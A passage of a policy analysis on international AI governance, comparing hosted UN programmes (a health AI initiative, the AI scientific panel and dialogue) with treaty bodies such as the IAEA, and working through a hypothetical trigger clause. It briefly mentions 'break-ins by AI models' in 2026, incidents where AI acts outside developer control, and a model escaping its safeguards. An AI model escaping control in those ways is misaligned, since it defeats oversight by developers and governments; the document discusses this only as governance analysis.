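Its products so far are guidance and training. Muralidharan, Ng and colleagues (2025) report in *Global Initiative on AI for Health (GI-AI4H)* that more than 25,000 people in 178 countries had used an online course on the ethics and governance of health AI. Several of the article's authors work for WHO, and the figure does not show how many people finished the course or changed their practice. A brief on AI in traditional medicine followed in 2025, and in 2026 the three agencies published a guide to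 intellectual property for health innovators, covering patents, trade secrets and ways to offer poorer countries lower prices. None of it is binding, and Health Policy Watch's *As Artificial Intelligence Drives Health Innovations, UN Agencies Launch Joint Strategic Guidelines* cites a warning that governments must turn voluntary frameworks into enforceable national rules.

The initiative shows that three agencies can start joint AI work without a treaty and draw participants from many countries. But the launch date is a poor guide to when the work begins. The agencies needed about 20 months after the announcement to produce detailed plans, even though two of them had already worked together on the subject for five years.

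### The safety institutes and their report

Two other AI bodies depend on national governments and have no UN agency as host. The first is the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which nine countries and the European Union launched in San Francisco in November 2024. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Each government pays for its own national institute, and Britain's coordinates the network. The members have run joint tests of models, including in several languages and on AI agents, to find out where their methods give different results.

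The network has technical staff that most UN agencies lack. But it is not strictly a programme, because it has no common budget or host agency, and a member can stop taking part whenever its government loses interest.

The second body produces the International AI Safety Report. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, Britain commissioned the report with the support of 28 countries and the EU, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio became its chair. The British government pays for the work and houses the secretariat. An interim version appeared in May 2024, six months after the summit. The first full edition followed in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, with two shorter updates in between.

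This speed was possible partly because few people had to agree. Pouget and colleagues explain that Britain set the procedures alone and gave the chair full editorial control. An advisory panel from 30 countries, the EU and the UN could comment and record dissent but could not block the text. The Irish member recorded an objection that the tone was "excessively negative". The same arrangement limited how far the report could represent global opinion, since only a few dozen countries took part, most of them rich. The report also covered only the risks of AI, although many governments care at least as much about the benefits, and it could not use companies' confidential data.

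Pouget and colleagues doubted that any one body could be fast, rigorous and politically inclusive. They proposed a slow UN assessment of a wide range of AI issues, with governments closely involved, and a separate annual report on advanced AI by independent scientists. They considered three hosts for the annual report: the institutes' network, which had an uncertain future; the OECD, which was somewhat exclusive; and the International Science Council, a non-governmental body with weaker funding. A project that uses an existing body avoids having to set up a new one, but it takes on that body's weaknesses. The General Assembly has since created its own scientific panel, and the British-backed report has continued alongside it.

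### The climate panel

The IPCC, which two UN bodies founded in 1988, is a much older precedent. Its 195 member governments elect a bureau of scientists, which selects each report's authors. The authors assess published research and send a first draft to expert reviewers, then a second draft to experts and governments. Government delegates then approve the summary for policymakers line by line.

Governments provide most of the IPCC's money through a voluntary trust fund, and the panel does not pay the scientists who write its reports. The IPCC has no founding treaty, but its first assessment, published in 1990, helped governments prepare for the negotiations on the UN climate convention, which they adopted in 1992.

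Line-by-line approval makes it difficult for a government to disown the findings later. But the process is slow, with a full cycle taking five to seven years, and critics have accused the panel of softening its projections to reach agreement. An AI panel that worked at this pace would describe systems that developers had long since replaced. Klein and Patrick suggest splitting the work among several panels, as governments did for the ozone layer, and adding real-time warnings of new dangers.

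The IPCC's success cannot be attributed entirely to its hosted form, either. The UN white paper notes that the panel began when political interest in the environment was high, just after the Montreal Protocol and the Brundtland report on sustainable development. Pouget and colleagues observe that later bodies of the same kind have not gained the same traction. The IPCC is evidence that two agencies can found a scientific authority that nearly all governments accept, but not that such attempts usually succeed.

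### Rivalry, dependence and money

Agencies that share a subject may compete for it. Klein and Patrick warn that a regime complex, with nobody in charge, can produce gaps, duplication and incoherence, and that it gives governments more room for forum shopping. They call cyberspace a cautionary tale of fragmentation, but the white paper presents cybersecurity as a subject that UN bodies have divided well. ITU helps countries set up response teams, the Office on Drugs and Crime deals with cybercrime, and the Office for Disarmament Affairs covers the conduct of states.

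The evidence on duplication is mixed. The agencies' tasks are reasonably distinct, but in 2018 the General Assembly set up two groups on state behaviour in cyberspace, one proposed by the United States and the other by Russia. That duplication came from a dispute between governments, and a new AI organisation would have the same governments as members. Rivalry between agencies is easier to manage. The health initiative, for example, gives each of its three founders a separate speciality and the same number of members on the steering committee. Even so, WHO and ITU had to urge the working groups in Singapore not to duplicate one another's work.

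Dependence on a host is harder to remedy. A programme inherits its host's politics, and Klein and Patrick describe ITU's leadership elections as increasingly contentious. National hosts can change direction even faster. In 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States turned its institute into a Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The network dropped "safety" from its name the same year. Spreading a programme over several hosts makes it less vulnerable to any one of them but slows its decisions, as the health initiative found.

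Donors can shape an agenda without giving orders. In Singapore, the evaluation group agreed that it needed a clear work plan and defined outputs to attract funding, and it intended to approach foundations, research councils and governments. This discipline can be healthy, but it favours work that produces visible results within a grant period, such as training courses and toolkits, over years of monitoring. Relying on unpaid experts causes a related problem, because the people who can afford to volunteer often come from rich universities or from companies with products to sell. The three agencies vet applicants for conflicts of interest and the steering committee sets the priorities, but neither measure helps if the only funding available is for other work.

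The most serious of these weaknesses is the lack of power to compel states, and advocates of informal bodies concede it. According to E-International Relations' *Low-Cost Institutions*, such bodies cannot adopt legally binding rules or enforce them strongly, so they are unsuited to problems where states have strong incentives to break their promises.

Agencies often get compliance without legal force. The UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination points out that neither WHO nor ICAO can enforce its findings, yet many countries write their standards into national law. WHO also checks vaccines against international standards before approving them for purchase, and it sometimes visits the factories. Vaccine makers let the inspectors in because UN agencies buy the vaccines WHO has approved. A programme for AI could gain similar access if large public buyers agreed to use only the systems it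 had evaluated.

That would work for companies that want the business. A military laboratory, or a developer whose government supports its refusal, could keep the evaluators out.

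## The case for starting inside a host and converting later

Advocates of a staged design accept that a hosted programme cannot force a reluctant government to accept evaluators, and that a treaty may take years. They would start with the programme and add powers as governments learn which dangers are real and whom they can trust. Erdélyi and Goldsmith's informal first stage and Belfield's phases follow the same logic. A fully staged design also includes a trigger, which is an event fixed in advance that obliges governments to take the next step.

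A body can convert by leaving its host and running its own administration, by acquiring its own legal personality, or by gaining powers over states and companies. These changes can happen separately. The best-known conversions in other fields concerned administration and legal status, but the argument for an AI organisation depends on the powers it would have.

### Why the UN's advisers did not propose an agency

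In October 2023 Guterres convened the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, whose terms of reference included a possible new agency for AI. Its report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), did not recommend founding one. The group concluded from its consultations that nobody had yet made the case for an agency with powers to monitor, verify and enforce, and that governments had little appetite for "an expensive new organization". Both reasons concern the politics of 2024 more than the nature of AI, so either could cease to apply.

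The group proposed seven lighter measures: a scientific panel, a policy dialogue, an exchange for technical standards, a network of training centres, a fund for countries short of computing power and data, a framework for sharing training data, and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat to support the rest.

It also described developments that might lead governments to reconsider founding an agency: the prospect of AI systems that nobody could control or contain, the deployment of systems that nobody could trace to a person, company or state, and signs of superintelligence. An agency founded at that point might write safety standards, monitor systems that threaten international peace, investigate incidents, verify that states meet their obligations and coordinate emergency responses.

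This list is a weak trigger because nobody is responsible for deciding whether AI has crossed a threshold, and nothing has to happen if it has. The wording is also open to dispute. A "prospect" of uncontrollable systems arguably existed already in 2024, but a government that opposes an agency could deny it even after the break-ins of 2026 by arguing that they happened during tests.

The advisory body warned that, with systems this fast and opaque, a response that waits for the threat to emerge may come too late, and it suggested that experts keep watch in the meantime. Its main precedent for gradual strengthening, the limits on chemical weapons, is discouraging. These limits took 94 years to develop from the Hague Conventions of 1899 and 1907, through the Geneva Protocol of 1925, to the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, and armies used poison gas on a large scale during that time.

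### A panel and a dialogue

Governments took up two of the seven proposals almost at once. In the Global Digital Compact, which the General Assembly adopted on 22 September 2024, they decided to create a scientific panel and start a dialogue on AI governance, but they gave the UN no authority over AI developers.

Settling the terms took another eleven months. The Assembly adopted Resolution 79/325 without a vote on 26 August 2025. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) gives the panel 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity, with no more than two from any country or employer. The panel produces one summary report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments and others together for up to two days a year. Neither the panel nor the dialogue covers military AI. The Secretary-General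 has to support both from existing resources, and donors may add voluntary contributions if they make them public.

The resolution therefore gave one body a mandate to assess evidence and the other a mandate to meet. Neither can demand information from a company or a government, and the United Nations says that neither is a regulator.

More than 2,600 people applied for the panel's 40 seats. The Assembly appointed the members in February 2026, and at their first meeting, on 3 March, they elected Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs. The panel still had to write its rules of procedure. Oweke, who had represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, says in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments could not agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague resolution. His bloc wanted governments to have some say in guiding the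 panel, but richer countries opposed any channel for government influence.

That independence suits a panel that only assesses evidence. If its findings ever triggered new duties for states, governments would probably demand more control over how the panel reaches those findings.

### From Geneva to Bridgetown

The panel finished its first report within about four months. It warned that AI could "cause catastrophic harm" and was outpacing governments' ability to adapt, according to UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*. The co-chairs chose not to make policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise the panel's work, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

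Governments discussed the report at the first Global Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations came from 163 countries (CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*). Guterres later said that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in any discussion on AI (allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026)). The meeting included many governments that other AI forums had left out, but it created no new powers and, GDN Online reported, was never meant to produce a treaty. The United States took part only at working level.

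The consultations held beforehand are a better guide to whether governments want conversion. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most of the others ranked safety first. The governments that would have to found an inspectorate were therefore asking mainly for help that existing agencies can already provide.

The Dialogue's second session is due in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027 (Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026)). Its new co-chairs will have to seek "common understandings" on priorities for AI governance. These will feed into a review of the Compact during the Assembly session that opens in September 2027, when governments may also decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue. They could add powers then, but Resolution 79/325 does not require them to consider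 doing so.

At the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety in Barbados on 23 November 2026, Guterres called on governments to develop a framework for managing AI risk "within the next year", backed by independent oversight (Dominican Republic Post's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight* (2026)). According to allAfrica, the framework would include shared safety measures; common approaches to testing, safeguards and standards; basic transparency requirements; independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models; and help for countries that need it to apply them. He also wanted countries to be free to take different approaches, according to EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026).

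Independent oversight of advanced models is close to the work the advisory body had reserved for a possible future agency. But the reports of the speech name no institution that would do it, and a Secretary-General can only propose it. The summit's call to action urged governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the global South (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). Two years after the Compact, the UN can assess AI and convene governments to discuss it, but it has no right to test a model or enter a data centre.

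### How two health funds left their hosts

The UN's AI bodies are too new to show whether conversion works, but global health has two completed cases. The advisory body named both as sources of lessons for its proposed AI fund.

The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria began work in January 2002 as a foundation under Swiss law. It had legal personality from the start but almost no administration, so WHO employed its staff and ran its payroll under a service agreement. Switzerland granted the fund immunities of its own in 2004. The service agreement ended on 31 December 2008, and the fund employed its staff directly from the next day.

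Leaving freed the fund from WHO's personnel and purchasing rules, but it then had to write its own staff rules, move its employees to new contracts and arrange their pensions and health insurance. It also had to seek its own immunities from other governments instead of relying on WHO's. Its purpose and grants did not change.

Gavi had more to change, because it started in 2000 as an alliance without legal personality, with a secretariat inside UNICEF, the UN children's agency, and a separate charity in the United States to hold money. In 2008 Gavi brought the alliance and the charity under one board, in a Swiss foundation. The secretariat left UNICEF at the start of 2009, and Switzerland granted Gavi immunities later that year. The burden was again mostly administrative, but it also included merging two boards. UNICEF kept a seat on the new board and continued to buy most of Gavi's vaccines,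 which was the work it did best.

Both funds left their hosts after seven to nine years, and both had large donors who gave specifically to them. The UN panel has no such income. A body that depends on existing UN resources cannot easily pay for its own administration, even if its members want to leave.

Neither fund became a treaty organisation, so no government had to ratify anything, and neither gained authority over states. A health ministry accepts their audits because it wants their grants, and it can refuse both. An AI fund or a workforce hub could convert the same way. For an inspectorate, the two cases show only that the administrative part of conversion is manageable.

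### Three decades of monitoring without a treaty in force

The test-ban case is closer to the problem of inspection. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in September 1996. That November the signatories set up a preparatory commission in Vienna, and its technical staff started work in March 1997. The commission has its own legal personality and staff, so it is not a hosted body. But it was still set up as a first stage, because the signatories wanted the monitoring system ready before the treaty entered into force.

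The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty calls for 337 stations and laboratories to detect tremors, underwater sound, low-frequency sound in the air and traces of radioactivity. More than 300 are in place, and the system detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017. It costs roughly $130 million a year, paid mainly through assessed contributions from the signatories, including the United States and China, which have not ratified the treaty. A preparatory body can therefore have compulsory dues and a working technical service long before its treaty enters into force.

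The Preparatory Commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization has not acquired the power to inspect. The treaty allows on-site inspections after a suspicious event, but only once it is in force. That requires ratification by all 44 states listed in its annex, so any one of them can hold up inspections indefinitely. After Russia withdrew its ratification in November 2023, nine of the required ratifications were missing.

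This kind of halfway stage would be less useful for AI. A monitoring network can learn a great deal about a nuclear explosion without entering the state that caused it, because the explosion shakes the ground in other countries. Power use might reveal a very large training run, but no sensor abroad can show whether the resulting model is dangerous. Evaluators need access to the model to find out, and a preparatory AI body could get that access only by consent.

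### Why conversion might never happen

A temporary arrangement that works tolerably well reduces the pressure to replace it, as Jupille and colleagues' theory predicts. UNAIDS and the IPCC have stayed with their hosts for decades, which shows that hosting can continue indefinitely, although they are not failed conversions because nobody designed them to convert. A body can also gain powers over time, as the IAEA did with inspection. If an AI body only assesses science or trains officials, staying with its host may do no harm. The danger is that governments will cite it as proof that they have dealt with the risks that need inspection.

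The hosts may also resist conversion. Oweke describes UN bodies that, as donor money shrinks, fight over AI mandates, lobby governments for stronger roles and interpret the rules in their own favour. Governments were unwilling to entrust the panel's secretariat to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies alone. That office coordinates the secretariat, and ITU and UNESCO supply some of its members. This arrangement prevents one agency from capturing the panel, but it also gives three agencies a reason to object if the work moves elsewhere. Gavi's settlement with UNICEF suggests promising each host a lasting role before conversion. For example, ITU could keep technical standards, and UNESCO could keep its reviews of countries' readiness for AI.

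Political attention is harder to preserve. At the General Assembly's high-level week in 2026, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017 (Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026)). Guterres leaves office at the end of December, and governments had not chosen his successor when he spoke in Barbados. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise saw the change of leadership as one reason the path ahead was unclear. Supporters of an immediate treaty could reasonably argue that governments should use this attention while it lasts.

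Whether to start inside a host depends on whether a useful treaty is within reach. The Dominican Republic Post describes international regulation as distant while the United States and China compete for the lead. If that is correct, governments lose little by starting inside a host and would do better to use the present alarm to agree on what will trigger the conversion, while none of them knows whose company will set it off. But a government unwilling to accept inspectors today may be just as unwilling to promise to accept them later.

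### A trigger clause, worked through

A usable trigger specifies an event, who decides whether it has happened, and a consequence with a deadline. International law limits what that consequence can be. A General Assembly resolution can instruct UN bodies and convene a conference, but it cannot oblige a state to admit inspectors. A treaty could, if states ratified inspection powers that stay dormant until the trigger is met. Such a treaty would take as long to ratify as any other, but a hosted body could work in the meantime.

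The following clause is invented for illustration. It assumes that a resolution has created a hosted AI body and required it to draft a treaty in advance.

1. **Event:** within 24 months, three separate incidents occur in which an advanced AI system acts outside its developer's control and causes serious harm in more than one country.
2. **Decision:** nine experts, none of them employed by a host agency or an AI developer, decide within 60 days whether an incident counts. Six votes are enough.
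3. **Consequence:** within 90 days of the third finding, a conference of states opens on the draft treaty. It has 12 months to adopt a text.
4. **Entry into force:** the treaty needs 40 ratifications, from states that together hold at least half of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers.
5. **Default:** if the conference adopts nothing, the hosted body closes two years later unless the General Assembly votes to renew it.

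Suppose incidents occur in March 2028, November 2028 and mid-January 2030. The first and third are 22 months apart, so they can trigger the clause. The experts must rule on the third by mid-March 2030, the conference opens by mid-June, and the deadline for a text is June 2031. If the third incident had occurred in May 2030, 26 months after the first, the clause would not have been triggered. Without the clause, governments would still have to agree to negotiate before they could begin drafting. The clause sets no deadline for ratification, which comes after the text is finished.

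The threshold for computing power determines who can block the treaty. According to Tanner and colleagues' summary of the UN panel's first report, the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in those 500 machines, China has about 15 per cent, and all other countries together have about 10 per cent. Any threshold above 25 per cent would therefore give the United States a veto, and any threshold above 85 per cent would give China one as well. A threshold of 50 per cent would require the United States but not China. A threshold of 20 per cent would remove the American veto, but the treaty might then take effect without the country that has most of the computing power.

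The clause also needs reliable reports of incidents. Guterres asked in Barbados for more openness about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua, but Resolution 79/325 created no register of them. A company that feared activating the clause would have a new reason not to report incidents. Governments could add a trigger that doesn't require harm to have occurred, such as evaluators finding that a model can escape every safeguard around it. The hosted body would then need access to the model, which developers could refuse.

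The riskiest provision is the default, which closes the body unless a vote renews it. It is meant to stop a temporary body from continuing for decades, but a government that dislikes all AI oversight could block the conference and then try to defeat the renewal vote, leaving no body at all. It would be safer to let the scientific work continue automatically and require a public vote every two years on whether to reopen the treaty talks.

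## What the IAEA comparison supports

A staged design relies on a body gaining powers after it starts work, and the IAEA is the best-known body to have done so. Supporters of a new treaty organisation also cite it, because its inspectors enter sensitive sites in most of the world. But the agency, founded in 1957, did not have its first comprehensive safeguards, a system of accounting and inspection, until 1971. It did not have a legal instrument designed to find hidden programmes until 1997.

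### From a speech to a right of inspection

President Dwight Eisenhower proposed the IAEA to the UN General Assembly on 8 December 1953. David Fischer's *Looking back* (1987) lists four tasks Eisenhower had in mind for it. The agency would draw down American and Soviet stocks of bomb material until neither side could launch a knockout attack. It would distribute the material for peaceful uses, check that recipients kept to those uses, and act as a clearing house for nuclear knowledge.

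Eighty-one nations approved the Statute, the agency's founding treaty, on 23 October 1956, and it entered into force on 29 July 1957, according to the IAEA Bulletin's *Milestones in the History of the IAEA* (2016). By then, the agency had no prospect of starting any of its four tasks soon. The disarmament plan had failed, there was a glut of nuclear material, and a UN conference in 1955 had made most of the secrets public. Fischer, who worked for the agency from its preparatory commission until 1981, recalls that it had "no safeguards and nothing to safeguard". The United States checked its own nuclear exports, and Euratom, the European atomic energy community, had its own system from 1958.

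The IAEA kept busy by giving technical assistance to developing countries and promoting radioisotopes. According to Fischer, the Statute mentions neither activity. Meanwhile, the agency's board spent week-long sessions arguing over which delegation should represent China.

Inspection rights came later and in instalments. Fischer set out the sequence in an article for the IAEA Bulletin (1997).

| Year | Safeguards system | What it covered | Main limit |
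|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 | First system | Research reactors up to 100 megawatts | The state had to approve each inspector and received a week's notice |
| 1965–68 | Expanded system | Reactors of all sizes, and plants that make or reprocess fuel | It dealt mainly with individual plants and shipments |
| 1971 | Comprehensive agreements | All nuclear material in a state | Routine visits reached only agreed points within a plant |
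| 1997 | Additional Protocol | Signs of undeclared activity as well | It applies only where a state accepts it |

The Soviet Union, India and some other developing countries strongly opposed the 1961 safeguards system. The system let governments choose the route inspectors took into, through and out of the country. The first inspection took place in 1962, at a research reactor in Norway. In 1963 the Soviet Union switched to supporting safeguards, which made the expanded system possible.

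The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which entered into force in 1970, required every party without nuclear weapons to conclude a safeguards agreement with the IAEA covering all its nuclear material. The industrial countries among them now faced inspection of their whole nuclear industry, and they secured tighter limits on inspections in return. The 1971 model agreement reduced the maximum number of visits and listed the tasks that inspectors could perform.

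The legal basis for these agreements was a clause that lets a member invite safeguards on its own plants. The United States persuaded Thailand's delegation to propose it at the 1956 conference. Hardly anyone expected it to matter, and Fischer and most of his colleagues thought it naive because they could not imagine a nation imposing inspections on itself. The agency now applies NPT safeguards under that clause.

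Iraq exposed the weakness of the 1971 model. It had joined the NPT and accepted inspections at its declared sites while running a secret weapons programme elsewhere, which inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. The model's drafters knew that a state might build hidden plants, but they left it to national intelligence services to find them. Inspectors could ask for special visits but hardly ever did. Fischer thinks the agency's preoccupation with accounting also drew attention away from Iraq and North Korea.

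The Additional Protocol of 1997 gives inspectors more information and wider access so they can look for activities a state has not declared. Each state has to accept it separately. By 30 June 2025, 144 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements had a protocol in force, according to the IAEA. Fischer considered whether countries that export nuclear goods might require buyers to accept the protocol. He thought this would put strong pressure on states but expected the exporters to hesitate. Chip exporters might be similarly reluctant to enforce AI safeguards.

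### How safeguards work

A state first declares its nuclear material and the design of its facilities. Plant operators then keep accounts, much as a bank does, and inspectors check them. The central figure is "material unaccounted for":

*material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − measured closing stock*

If a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 200 kg and ships 180 kg, its books should show 520 kg. If inspectors measure 519 kg, they have to decide whether the missing 1 kg is a measurement error or a theft. This is harder at large plants. At a plant that processes 8,000 kg a year, a measurement error of 1 per cent is 80 kg, ten times the 8 kg that the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb. Inspectors therefore supplement the accounts with seals, cameras and sampling.

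The secretariat draws a conclusion about each state and reports problems to the 35-country Board of Governors. The Board can find a state in non-compliance by majority vote and refer the case to the UN Security Council. Only the Council can impose binding sanctions, and any of its five permanent members can veto them.

Even a mature inspectorate like the IAEA gives its fullest assurance about fewer than half the countries it covers. In 2024 it applied safeguards in 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 facilities and other locations, according to an IAEA summary. Energy Jobline's *IAEA Applied Safeguards for 190 States* reports that the agency could conclude for only 75 of those states that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use. For another 61 states with an Additional Protocol, it could vouch only for declared material because it was still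 assessing whether there was anything undeclared.

The workforce behind this is small, at about 350 inspectors, according to Borchers in *Zahlen, bitte! 350 inspectors for global nuclear safety*. Inspectors spent more than 14,000 days in the field in 2023, according to Nuclear Engineering International, or around 40 days each. The IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) allots €171.4 million to nuclear verification in 2026, which is 39 per cent of the operating budget funded by members' dues. Members froze the regular budget at €442.1 million, with no adjustment for inflation, although the amount of material under safeguards keeps growing.

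### An inspectorate that also hosts programmes

Besides the inspections it is known for, the IAEA runs large development programmes on subjects such as cancer treatment, food safety and water. It expects to have €129.1 million for technical cooperation in 2026, on top of the regular budget. A further €159.4 million of planned operating work is outside the regular budget and will go ahead only if donors pay for it. The agency also runs a joint centre on nuclear techniques in agriculture with the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization.

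The IAEA combines features of an organisation and a programme, so the two options are not sharply separate. It pays for most of its inspections with compulsory dues but relies heavily on donors for its training and technical help. This arrangement does not suggest that the training needed a treaty organisation of its own. The training may have helped the inspectorate, though, by giving countries with little nuclear industry a reason to belong.

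IAEA members still argue over how to divide the budget. The G77 (2026), a bloc of developing countries, wants it to treat peaceful uses, safety and safeguards as equally important. Iran's mission to the UN in Vienna (2026) complains that safeguards absorb most of the regular budget and leave technical cooperation dependent on donations. Safeguards take the largest share, but at 39 per cent it is less than half. The EU replies, in effect, that safeguards are legal obligations and will probably need more money.

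An AI inspectorate would probably face the same dispute. In the consultations before the UN's first AI dialogue, governments ranked help with building their own capacity above safety. An agency that offered only inspections would give most potential members little reason to join.

### What 43 studies have made of the comparison

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz, a researcher at Uppsala University, searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for articles and reports in English, then checked their reference lists for more. She included only works that were mainly about the risks or governance of AI and drew explicitly on the nuclear field.

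She sorts the works into four problem areas:

- the early development and control of a transformative technology;
- international security and strategy;
- international institutions and agreements;
- domestic safety regulation.

Her main finding is that the analogy can be useful even where the two technologies are not very similar. It supplies concepts, such as deterrence, that help researchers describe how rivals behave. It also offers warnings, such as the failure of the Baruch Plan, an American proposal after the Second World War to put dangerous nuclear work under an international body. The Soviet Union rejected it. One of the studies she reviews concludes that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance, and that rivals would distrust an AI agreement that did the same. Governments also seriously discussed international control of nuclear technology, which makes it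 easier to discuss similarly ambitious ideas for AI.

This is a good reason to study nuclear history, but not to copy the IAEA. Hatz reports that most analyses of an "IAEA for AI" stress the model's limits, and many of the analysts would rather combine features of several institutions.

Her selection rules also limit what the count of 43 shows. She excluded works that discussed the analogy without closely examining a nuclear case or theory, and works that argued for extending existing agreements or law to specific uses of AI. The sample therefore leans towards people who see lessons in nuclear history, and it is a poor guide to how well existing bodies could do the job.

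### Counting uranium and counting chips

Nuclear safeguards depend on materials that are hard to make and easy to detect. *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI* (Afina and Lewis, 2023) points out that inspectors can discover hidden nuclear work from tiny traces of plutonium or enriched uranium. It concludes that IAEA-style verification would not work for AI because AI is mostly software.

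AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) describes the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something others can't get without them. Computing power is the nearest equivalent in AI, but smugglers have reportedly moved large numbers of advanced Nvidia chips to China despite tight controls. Chinese manufacturers may in time catch up, and better algorithms let developers do more with fewer chips. In Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026), the Russian political scientist Vadim Kozyulin called verification practically impossible, citing the secrecy of advanced work and the number of people who use AI.

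Defenders of the comparison want inspectors to monitor chips instead of software. Brundage, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, thinks the supply chain for computing is much easier to monitor than the nuclear one. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates the manufacture of the most advanced chips and relies on machines from one Dutch company, ASML, whereas nine countries have nuclear weapons. Hatz describes a 2023 study in which Mauricio Baker similarly argues that governments could make an AI treaty no harder to verify than past nuclear arms control agreements, if they focus on hardware and develop the methods in advance.

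A chip register could work rather like nuclear accounting. The number of chips made, minus the number scrapped, should equal the number in known places. Counting chips can show who is able to train a very large model, but not who has obtained one. Stealing plutonium leaves a plant's accounts short by the amount taken, but a thief can copy a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, without removing the original or changing the chip count.

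Inspectors can measure how highly a state has enriched its uranium, which indicates how close the material is to weapons grade, but they cannot tell from the number of chips what the chips are doing. They would also need access to the models themselves.

Brundage accepts much of this. He thinks an agency could track the ten largest data centres and the ten most capable models, but that tracking the top 100 or 1,000 would be far harder. It might also struggle to discover that a company had switched off an important safety feature. He compares this "last mile" to verifying whether Iran had decided to build a weapon, which is harder than verifying large-scale enrichment.

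The two sides are closer than their conclusions suggest. Both treat concentrated hardware as what an agency could control, but they differ over how long it will matter. Chip accounting gives inspectors a reasonable place to start if dangerous capabilities stay within a few enormous data centres for years. But if models that anyone can download become good enough for most purposes, a possibility the AI Frontiers essay raises, inspectors could account for every chip and still miss most of the danger.

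### Whose facilities inspectors would enter

Governments ran the early nuclear programmes, while private companies lead in AI. This difference, which several works in Hatz's review treat as a reason to doubt the comparison, is a weaker objection than it seems. IAEA inspectors already visit commercial power plants, including one at Ohi owned by a Japanese utility. The safeguards agreement binds the state, which makes its companies comply. AI companies have more valuable secrets to protect than most electricity suppliers, but a government could still require them by law to admit inspectors.

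It is less clear that the governments that matter most would want this. The NPT requires safeguards only from states without nuclear weapons, according to the treaty text in Hiroshima for Peace's *International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)*. The five recognised nuclear-weapon states have the most advanced weapons programmes but the fewest obligations to allow inspections, though they accept some voluntarily.

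The United States and China already have AI capability that others may want, much as the nuclear-weapon states had nuclear weapons in 1968. An agency checking the most advanced models would have to start in those two countries. The IAEA's record shows that leading powers can agree on inspections of everyone else, but not that they will open their own leading laboratories to an international staff. The bargain they made over nuclear weapons suggests that they would try to avoid doing so.

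### Speed and agreement

The IAEA could take decades because the physics stayed the same. The same uranium mattered in 1997 as in 1957, even though the ways of enriching it had improved. Even after the Board approved the 1971 model, the agency and Euratom took six years to negotiate their agreement and bring it into force. An AI agreement that fixed technical limits in its main text might be out of date before it took effect, so its parties would have to let an expert body revise those limits without another round of ratification.

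Inspectors also need enough warning to act on what they find. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran aimed to keep the country about a year away from having enough material for a bomb, which would have left time for diplomacy. Brundage thinks some important changes in AI could conceivably take only hours, minutes or seconds, though the most dangerous activities may take months. He says nobody knows yet. If the shorter estimates are right, annual inspections would be of little use, and an agency would need continuous monitoring, perhaps by the kind of AI auditors he suggests.

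Even a fast and well-equipped agency needs governments that agree on what it is for. Stewart (2023), in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, argues that states act together only once they agree that a threat is credible and agree on what it is. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown what nuclear weapons do. Stewart saw no comparable agreement on how AI could cause a catastrophe, and Afina and Lewis wrote in the same month that there was no hard scientific evidence of an existential risk.

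That part of the criticism is now out of date. The UN's scientific panel warned in 2026 that AI could cause catastrophic harm, and the break-ins by AI models gave governments actual incidents to discuss. But no event like Hiroshima has settled the question, and governments disagree about which risks should take priority.

Nuclear history also suggests that agreement on the danger is not enough. The United States presented the Baruch Plan within a year of Hiroshima, when the danger was already clear, but the plan failed. Safeguards advanced after 1963, when American and Soviet views on them began to converge. One study in Hatz's review argues that the NPT became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop more countries from acquiring the bomb. By this reasoning, a frightening AI accident would help an agency only if the United States and China also concluded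 that they would gain from the same restrictions.

### Iran: finding facts and enforcing rules

Checking whether a state is breaking the rules is a separate job from making it stop, and the IAEA does only the first. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*, emphasises that the agency can inspect, assess the evidence and report, but cannot punish a country.

The IAEA did its own job well in the first Iranian crisis. It issued 30 reports between June 2003 and September 2010 on Iran's nuclear programme, including secret work dating back to the 1980s, according to USIP's *Iran and the IAEA*. Its Board found Iran in non-compliance on 24 September 2005 and referred the case to the Security Council on 4 February 2006. Four rounds of sanctions followed.

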